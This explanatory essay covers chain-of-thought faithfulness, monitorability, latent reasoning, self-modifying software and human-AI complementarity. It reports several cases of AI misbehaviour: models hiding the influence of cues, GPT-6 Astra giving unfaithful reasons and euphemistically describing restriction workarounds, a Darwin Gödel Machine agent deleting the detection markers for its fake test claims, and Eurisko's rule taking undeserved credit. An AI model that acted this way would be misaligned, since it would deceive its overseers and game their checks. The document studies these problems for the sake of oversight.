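Readable reasoning can still be misleading about how a model reached its answer. In a common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when it sees the cue, the cue probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention this.

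Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test on exam questions. When the cue changed R1's answer, R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. But when Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of cue the same year, both R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed to mention the cue they had used.

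How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Part of this difference may have an innocent explanation, since a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working and the model has to address the conflict, whereas a helpful hint may point to an answer it would have reached anyway. Even so, someone testing only harmful hints would have concluded that R1 was almost perfectly faithful.

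Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. A model may answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when asked separately whether the second is longer than the first, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and if this happens regularly, something other than the arguments is probably producing the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such contradictions in ordinary questions and finds that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

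The same training that makes reasoning models' language less like ordinary prose may also make their written reasoning more faithful to how they reach their answers. Rewarding text for looking good to a reader encourages a model to give attractive reasons, whether or not they are the real ones. Chua and Evans found some evidence that this kind of reward makes models less faithful. Rewarding only the final answer removes that encouragement, but it also stops rewarding ordinary prose.

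OpenAI deliberately accepted this trade-off. Its chief scientist explains in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company has tried not to supervise its models' chains of thought, so that training gives them no direct reason to hide anything there. OpenAI also hid these chains of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly because people who can see the text will want it to look presentable.

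Training that rewards only answers does not guarantee more informative written reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined reports that monitorability improves by itself early in this kind of training. They found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, especially on varied problems and practice in following instructions. A model could also get better at reasoning without becoming more transparent.

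### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model does not have to reason in words. In a chain of thought, it uses its final vector, a list of several thousand numbers, to choose the next word, and feeds only that word into the next pass. A model that fed back the vector instead could pass on far more information than a choice among 100,000 words, which carries about 17 bits.

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues, working with Meta, tried feeding the whole vector back into the model instead of a word. They called the method COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". Their small model could keep several possible next steps open at once, whereas writing out a step means choosing one. The method did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required searching ahead, but worse on school mathematics problems.

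A chain of thought stays readable mainly because its words already have meanings in a human language. The vectors used in this kind of reasoning never had such meanings, and training can adjust each of them directly to suit the next step of the calculation. People could still understand them in principle, but researchers would have to study them with the methods they already use on a network's inner layers, without a text to help them.

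Redwood Research proposes a way to measure how much reasoning a model can do between one written word and the next. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations that each depend on the one before and do not pass through text. The count for a standard transformer is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ *w* + log₂ *t* + 17)

where *w* is the number of numbers in the vector, *t* is the number of pieces of text the model is reading, and both logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms come in because a computer can add numbers in pairs at the same time, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds, not seven. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 pieces of text, each layer counts for 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model for 5,160.

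| The same 60 layers, used in different ways | Longest chain without text |
|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 words of reasoning | 5,160 |
| Runs through its layers twice before each word | 10,320 |
| Takes 1,000 reasoning steps in vectors | 5,160,000 |

Writing more words does not raise the count, because a person can inspect the reasoning at each word. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Redwood Research admits that the measure has faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because some of its calculations have many steps but do very little, and the measure does not account for whether the words between the steps make sense.

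No leading commercial model is publicly known to have replaced its chain of thought with vectors, as COCONUT does. The nearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before producing a word. The design is attractive because studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

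Looping is not a complete break with earlier designs, because Astra still writes a chain of thought and an ordinary transformer also writes nothing between its layers. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice has the same unwritten depth as a 120-layer model that runs them once. How much unwritten depth a loop adds depends on how many times the block repeats. In response to the reports, Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and he promised to share more about the design.

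His critics worried more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had put their names to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. One advantage of basing a standard on something like Redwood Research's count is that a company can calculate it from a model's design before training.

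### Astra's shorter chains of thought

Early in 2026, OpenAI's post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that a model that cannot choose how its reasoning looks is unlikely to be able to disguise it. But by September, OpenAI was reporting that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among the most important facts about the release.

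In the main tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did a task, and a second model read its chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the question might be whether added information had changed Astra's answer, or which theorems it had used to solve a problem. The score is the share of cases the second model gets right when the behaviour is present, multiplied by the share it gets right when the behaviour is absent. If those shares are 80% and 90%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A model that always reported the behaviour would score zero, because it would be wrong every time the behaviour was absent.

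Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of text, and OpenAI attributes most of the gap to missing text. Astra writes less than Sol, often leaves out evidence the reader needs, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. Most of the gap closes when Astra writes at length, so the main problem is that its text is incomplete. Missing text is not evidence of alien thinking, but it does remove evidence that the thinking is not alien.

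Some of the decline remains in longer texts. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought was unfaithful and gave what looked like independent reasons for them. Astra's wording was also vaguer than Sol's in some programming tasks. Sol wrote more openly that it was getting round a restriction, while Astra often described the same workaround as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate. People use euphemisms too, so the vagueness hardly makes Astra more alien, but it does make the text less useful.

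In the same health test, however, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a doctor reading only the answers would have learned more from Astra. OpenAI found the same improvement on a set of encoded science questions.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra separately. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the institute had found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". The institute also found that Astra could solve much harder problems without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI, the institute suggested that the length of task Astra can do this way, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. That would be like going from tasks that take a person three minutes to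 tasks that take half an hour. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to show its working, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it.

Astra also has much more control over its text. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as entirely in lowercase. For texts of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. This suggests that the wording of the text depends less than it used to on the work of finding the answer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where it was told to, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so more often in some of those tests.

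### Why the text is becoming less informative

The evidence is mixed on whether the looped design caused the overall decline. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its text. That statement does not cover the growth in Astra's silent ability, which OpenAI found to be correlated with this control. Redwood Research calls the cause of the decline unclear but thinks a deeper design could have contributed significantly.

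A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), gives this view some support. It found that some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without text, as does getting better at predicting text, which every developer is trying to achieve. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they conclude that the chain of thought will become a poorer guide as models become more intelligent.

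Pachocki had already given three reasons in *An Alien Mind* for relying less on written reasoning. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything. None of these reasons requires a machine to think in a foreign way. People who become experts also write down fewer steps and choose more carefully which ones to show.

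Pachocki still ends his essay by warning of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". He argues that a mind produced by a process so unlike the human one may not generalise from human principles as people do. He hopes to improve the chain of thought and combine it with monitors that read a network's internal numbers directly. Such monitors could work on a model that writes nothing, but they would have the same limitation as the J-lens, which puts silent steps into words only when suitable words exist.

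## Software that changes itself

Martin came to expect that software would breed its own successors. If it does, how much people still have to design will depend on whether the software can change its weights, its code or the procedure it uses to improve itself.

A spam filter changes its weights when it learns to treat the word "prize" as more suspicious. It changes its code if it writes a new check on the sender's address. If it also rewrites the rule for deciding which changes to keep, it has changed its improvement procedure.

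| What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The code and the training procedure | KataGo, learning from games against itself |
| Code | How the system picks and tests changes | The Darwin Gödel Machine |
| The improvement procedure | Sometimes only the goal | Eurisko, in part, and the Gödel machine, in theory |

A ten-line edit to a program is usually far easier to understand than small adjustments to a billion of a model's weights, because programmers have spent decades making code readable and there is no such tradition for weights. Software that changes more of itself is therefore not necessarily harder to follow.

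### Why self-change might lead beyond understanding

The argument that self-changing software will become impossible to follow goes roughly like this:

1. Each version of the software is the work of the version before it.
2. No person designs the steps.
3. People do not understand what nobody designed.
4. Small departures from human design build up over many versions.
5. So people will eventually be unable to follow how the software works.

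The chain of versions can help people as well as hinder them. A developer who keeps every version can compare each with its parent and read only what changed, whereas biologists have no such record of how the eye evolved.

People also design more of the process than the argument implies. They write the first version, choose the programming language and decide what counts as an improvement. A language model that proposes the changes has learned to program largely from code people wrote.

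Thompson and Layzell explained most of how an evolved chip worked, so the premise that people do not understand what nobody designed is false as a general rule. A more accurate claim is that undesigned software comes without an explanation, so somebody has to look for one.

Whether the code drifts further from what people can follow depends on what the process rewards. If the score ignores readability, the code can become more and more tangled without lowering the score. Tidy code has some benefit when a program must read its own code to edit it, but later versions might be able to work with a tangle that no person could. Even then, if each change is understandable, the main obstacle to understanding the result is the length of the series of changes. The argument supports a worry about software that nobody studies as it changes much better than it supports the claim that machines could think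 in ways people cannot understand even in principle.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good made a different and more famous argument about machines that design machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959, and reports that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people.

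Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, that successor designs one 5 points better still, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's conclusion on similar grounds. Improvements may become harder to find, and the machines may run short of other resources, such as computing power for experiments.

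Good's argument that machines could surpass people does not show that people would be unable to follow them. Machines produced by an intelligence explosion could explain every design clearly. A program that kept rewriting itself could also become incomprehensible without getting any better.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected a theory of the brain to explain part of that machine's behaviour. He thought machines would design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But people may be able to learn a principle they could not have guessed. In the fuller version of his passage on Bookmate, Good says the machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us" how to control it, which assumes that people could follow the instructions.

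### A program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford around 1980, was an early program that changed part of its own improvement procedure. It grew out of AM, his earlier program that explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has very few examples, try a more general version". AM used its rules to find new concepts but could not find good new rules, and Lenat came to think this was why it ran out of discoveries. Lenat's *EURISKO* explains that the new program could study and alter its own rules, including the rules for altering rules.

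Eurisko's best-known success was in a science-fiction war game called Traveller. Entrants to the 1981 national tournament had a budget of a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet of warships under long, complicated rules. Eurisko ran simulated battles between designs over many nights, and Lenat reviewed the results each morning and steered the program away from bad ideas. The winning fleet it produced had nearly a hundred ships, mostly small, slow and well armed, while most opponents had far fewer, larger ones. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to reward mobility, and Eurisko won again with a fleet that would destroy its own damaged ships so that they did not slow down the others. Lenat stopped entering after the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time.

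The fleets differed sharply from those experienced players built, but nobody needed a new concept to understand them. Once the fleets had won, players could see which rules the designs exploited. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

Lenat took longer to understand another of Eurisko's inventions. The program gave each rule a value based partly on the discoveries it had contributed to, and one new rule soon had almost the highest value possible. He eventually found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he might add, he ended up putting a small part of the code where they could not alter it.

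The rule was puzzling because Lenat assumed it was useful. Its method was simple, and a person might have thought of it too. When software changes itself, a score can stop measuring what people think it measures, and they may then look for a sophisticated explanation of a simple trick.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown later attributed much of the programs' success to how Lenat had written them. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and made new concepts by changing those programs slightly. One such program tested whether two lists were equal by going through them together and comparing each pair of items until both lists ran out. Without the comparison, it would test only whether the lists were the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. Small changes often gave meaningful results because Lisp is so close to mathematics.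 But a heuristic written in Lisp was much longer, and a small change to it usually produced nonsense. For Eurisko, Lenat therefore divided each heuristic into many short labelled parts, so that a change to one part was more likely to make sense.

On this account, Eurisko could change itself usefully because a person had found the right notation for it. That makes the program less alien than its results suggest, and helps explain why the early excitement faded. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to learn why AM had succeeded or failed.

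### Proof before every change

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that must prove each change to itself useful before making it. As long as its goal was stated correctly, such a program could not reward a rule for taking undeserved credit. Schmidhuber named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

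The machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, whatever it knows about its surroundings, and a goal expressed as a number to maximise. One part of the program works on ordinary problems while another searches for new code and a proof that switching to it would increase the expected value of the goal. If it finds both, the machine makes the switch. It can change any part of its code, and Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), a short history of the field, that it may even delete its proof searcher if it can prove that this is best.

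A few changes are easy to prove useful. If a program computes 2 × *n* by adding *n* to itself, and multiplying is faster on its hardware, a short proof shows that multiplying gives the same answer sooner. It is much harder to prove that a program for fixing software will fix more bugs if it has a tool for running tests. The proof would need a formal description of the bugs the program will meet and how it will react to the tool. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a testing tool designed for one setting may confuse a program in another, and they consider such proofs impossible in practice. Schmidhuber's guarantee covers only improvements that the machine can prove, and some useful changes may have no proof at all.

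A working Gödel machine might still be hard to follow. Each change would come with a proof that it served the stated goal, but people could check the proof without understanding why the change worked, as with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with an ordinary program that lets it read, edit and run files. The program can rewrite its own code, but the language model's weights stay fixed. At the start, the agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats five steps:

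1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and gives it more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

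After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in public software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some of the gain on the 50 tasks came from choosing the agent that happened to do best on them.

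Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without some of its parts. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off, so having better agents do the editing did help. Without an archive, one bad change made every later improvement harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. The best agent's improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

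These improvements were ordinary, and programmers had already thought of features like them. The system learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, to replace a particular piece of text, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could lead to increasingly complex and uninterpretable logic. Their results show little sign of this, but 80 rounds are too few to rule it out.

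In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop claiming that they had used tools when they had not. An agent might write a fake record showing that its code had passed tests it never ran. The scoring program detected such claims using special markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the program could no longer find the false claims. Like Eurisko's credit-taking rule, this change raised the score without fixing the problem. The researchers could see what had happened because they had kept every version of the code.

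The system was also expensive, and one run took about two weeks. Its best agent did worse than the leading commercial agents of the time. The system could not change how it chose parents or maintained the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other projects, *Gödel Agent* and *Hyperagents*, let a system edit its own modification procedure as well.

### Evolved code that people can read

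AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, comes closer to the breeding that Martin described. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it uses the same procedure that filled the delivery van, but applies it to programs and has a language model write the variants. AlphaEvolve changes the programs it is working on, not itself. But its developers used it to speed up part of the training of Gemini, the model that writes its variants, and reported that this reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

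One of its discoveries concerns Google's data centres. When a job arrives, software has to choose a machine for it. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are free, no further jobs can use those processors, so the capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to rank the machines, and Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the formula it found:

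score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The highest score wins. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |
| B | 4 | 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.125 | −4.88 |
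| C | 4 | 8 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |

The last two terms of the formula add up to 2 if the job would take equal shares of both resources, and to more otherwise. Machine B scores badly because the job would leave it with 28 GB of memory and only two processors to use it. Machines with plenty of room score better on the first two terms, so A ranks ahead of C.

Anyone who knows fractions can follow the formula. The Google DeepMind team reported that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and that they preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read it, predict what it would do and correct it. People learned by testing that these four terms, equally weighted, suit Google's jobs better than some other mixture, but reading the formula does not explain why.

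Some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are harder to read. It also found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 tables of numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard method since 1969 had needed 49. The code it evolved to search for such methods is readable, but the method the code found is a long list of coefficients. A mathematician can check the list by multiplying everything out, though nobody can explain from it why 48 multiplications are enough.

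People are also more involved than the word "evolution" suggests. They supply a description of the problem, a simple first program and a way to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This counts against the premise that no person designs the steps, though the experts designed the conditions for the search rather than each change.

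### How much of its own development Claude does

By 2026 AI companies were using their models for much of the ordinary work of building new ones. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

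In September Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the share as 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least a large part of the task under close direction, but none of the work was fully autonomous. The increase is less dramatic than it looks, because a modest improvement can be enough for Claude to go from doing a large part of many tasks to doing most of them.

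Both figures come from Anthropic, and the second also depends on Claude's judgement. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then rated the degree of automation. Outsiders cannot check the ratings without access to the records.

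Greater use of AI need not mean faster progress. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month. Two tests of making AI training faster suggest one reason. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos Preview made some training code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The evaluation organisation METR gave six models code that people had already improved many times, and let each spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Models seem to be very good at finding improvements, but much less so once people have already made most of them.

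People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

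### Whether the loop sustains itself

METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, while others reserve the term for development without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to speed up without additional researchers or computing power.

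Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. In the past, to keep up the same pace, companies have had to roughly double their research effort each time the efficiency of their training methods doubled. Each doubling of efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. So the loop can sustain itself only if an extra 4.5 points makes research roughly twice as productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a productivity gain of about 15% per point.

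They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which matches growth of 9% per point over 16 points. Growth of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. The true factor is probably below four, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

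This is evidence that an explosion is not already under way, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect appears to be growing. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips. But AI might speed up only work that is easy to check, or be held up until experiments finish. METR's researchers find none of the reasons for a slowdown overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

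### Who still reads the code

Most of the code in these examples is readable, but people may not read it. If everyone now produces eight times as much code, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would need the whole working day to read them all at the same speed. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. The obstacle is speed and length, as Wiener expected, and it would exist even if Claude programmed exactly like a person.

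There is less evidence on how well people understand the code they do read. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Good code here includes code that another engineer can understand and build on. These were impressions rather than measurements, and not all staff shared them. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

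Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. When the company tested this on past changes, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of these bugs, which shows that Claude can add to human review, but not that it could replace it, because the test included none of the bugs that people catch and Claude might miss. A model that reviews code written by a similar model may also miss the same mistakes, much as the same trick worked against two Go programs of different designs.

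People see even less of the agents' work as it happens. About 30,000 agents were active at any time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Automated monitors check every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person.

More reviewers would help people keep up with the code, but not understand the weights of the models it produces.

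## Whether machines are worth more when they think differently

A company can make money from a machine whose work nobody there understands. Martin expected this to happen often, and Kelly added that a machine's difference from people is itself valuable. The economic claim comes down to this:

1. Machines that think unlike people can do things that people cannot.
2. Their owners can profit from the results without understanding them.
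3. So difference itself is a source of wealth.

The second premise is true of many jobs. The dispatcher who follows the evolved loading plan earns £22 whether or not he understands why the most valuable parcel stays behind. The first premise confuses thinking differently from people with outperforming them, because a machine that follows human steps a million times faster can also do things that people cannot. The difference adds value only if the machine would be worth less doing the job equally well in the human way. A calculator would be worth just as much. But a machine might be worth less if its value came from making different mistakes from those working alongside it, or from detecting what its owner's rivals overlook.

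### Two judges who are each right 80% of the time

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, the results look like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 64 | 16 |
| **Person wrong** | 16 | 4 |

If a person and a machine each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and only 4 of their wrong answers fall on the same questions, at least one of them is right on 96. If they get the same 20 questions wrong, at least one is right on only 80, and the machine adds no correct answers to the person's. The machine is equally accurate in both cases, so the 16 extra correct answers come entirely from the machine making different mistakes from the person.

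Using both judges helps only if someone can tell which one to trust when they disagree. The two disagree on 32 questions, and anyone who settles those by tossing a coin will get about 16 right, for a total of about 80, which is no better than either judge alone. Someone who picks the right judge three times out of four reaches 88, and reaching 96 requires picking the right one every time.

Differences between judges have some value even when no one can reliably tell which judge is right, because disagreement shows which answers need checking. When the two judges agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time, so someone using them could accept those answers and send the other 32 questions to a specialist. This works only if the judges' errors are unrelated. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation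 when they and the AI have relied on the same information. These people count the shared evidence twice and become too sure of it.

### How much the errors really differ

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a real version of this exercise with 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe or its answer deceptive. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the people or the model had it would have scored 78.0%. If their errors had been unrelated, that score would have been about 87%, so the overlap in errors removed around two-fifths of the possible gain over the model alone. Pairing people with a model still gave a higher ceiling than pairing two models from different companies.

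Almost none of that gain was available in practice. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and types of help for the raters. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that the best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The raters in that study were not experts, so specialists might add more.

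Showing people a machine's suggestions can remove the difference in thinking that helped them catch its mistakes. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, Shi's unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who saw three possible answers from the model, each with a reason, were right 20.6% of the time. The raters who saw the answers did better than the unaided raters on questions that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups.

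There is also a mathematical reason why a sensible person may gain little from a machine. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a forecaster who knows that a model is somewhat informative but not exactly how good it is. The forecaster can be certain of gaining from the model only if

overlap between their errors < the model's minimum link to the truth × the share of the forecaster's variation that is error

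The overlap and the link are covariances, which are positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the link is at least 0.5, the overlap must be below 0.2 when error makes up 40% of the variation in the person's forecasts, and below 0.05 when error makes up only 10%. So the machine has to differ more from a
 person who forecasts better. If the errors are unrelated or tend to cancel out, the condition always holds.

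Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of language models and found that the errors overlapped. Telling a model to focus on factors other forecasters might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. Some overlap is to be expected from models trained on human text.

Adding a model that makes different mistakes is more useful than buying several similar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more errors than inaccurate ones. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one was right. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's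 90.5%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer.

### What happens when people and machines work together

Most experiments on working with AI let a person see the machine's answer and then decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

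The average hides an important pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One group of researchers used the same design for two tasks with equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Perfect choice, if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
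| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If they are right, the value of a machine that thinks differently depends on who uses it. This is a problem for Martin's hope that people would benefit most where machines went far beyond them, because people are least able to tell a brilliant answer from a bad one in those cases.

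Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that had almost no overlap with the earlier ones. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better of the two. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain mistakes. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first.

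Neither average measures how much thinking differently is worth, because both depend on how people and machines shared the work. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and machines did separate parts of the task. The 2024 analysis also found that people and machines working together did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions. A writer can keep one good sentence from a machine's draft and delete the rest, while someone choosing between two diagnoses usually has to commit to one.

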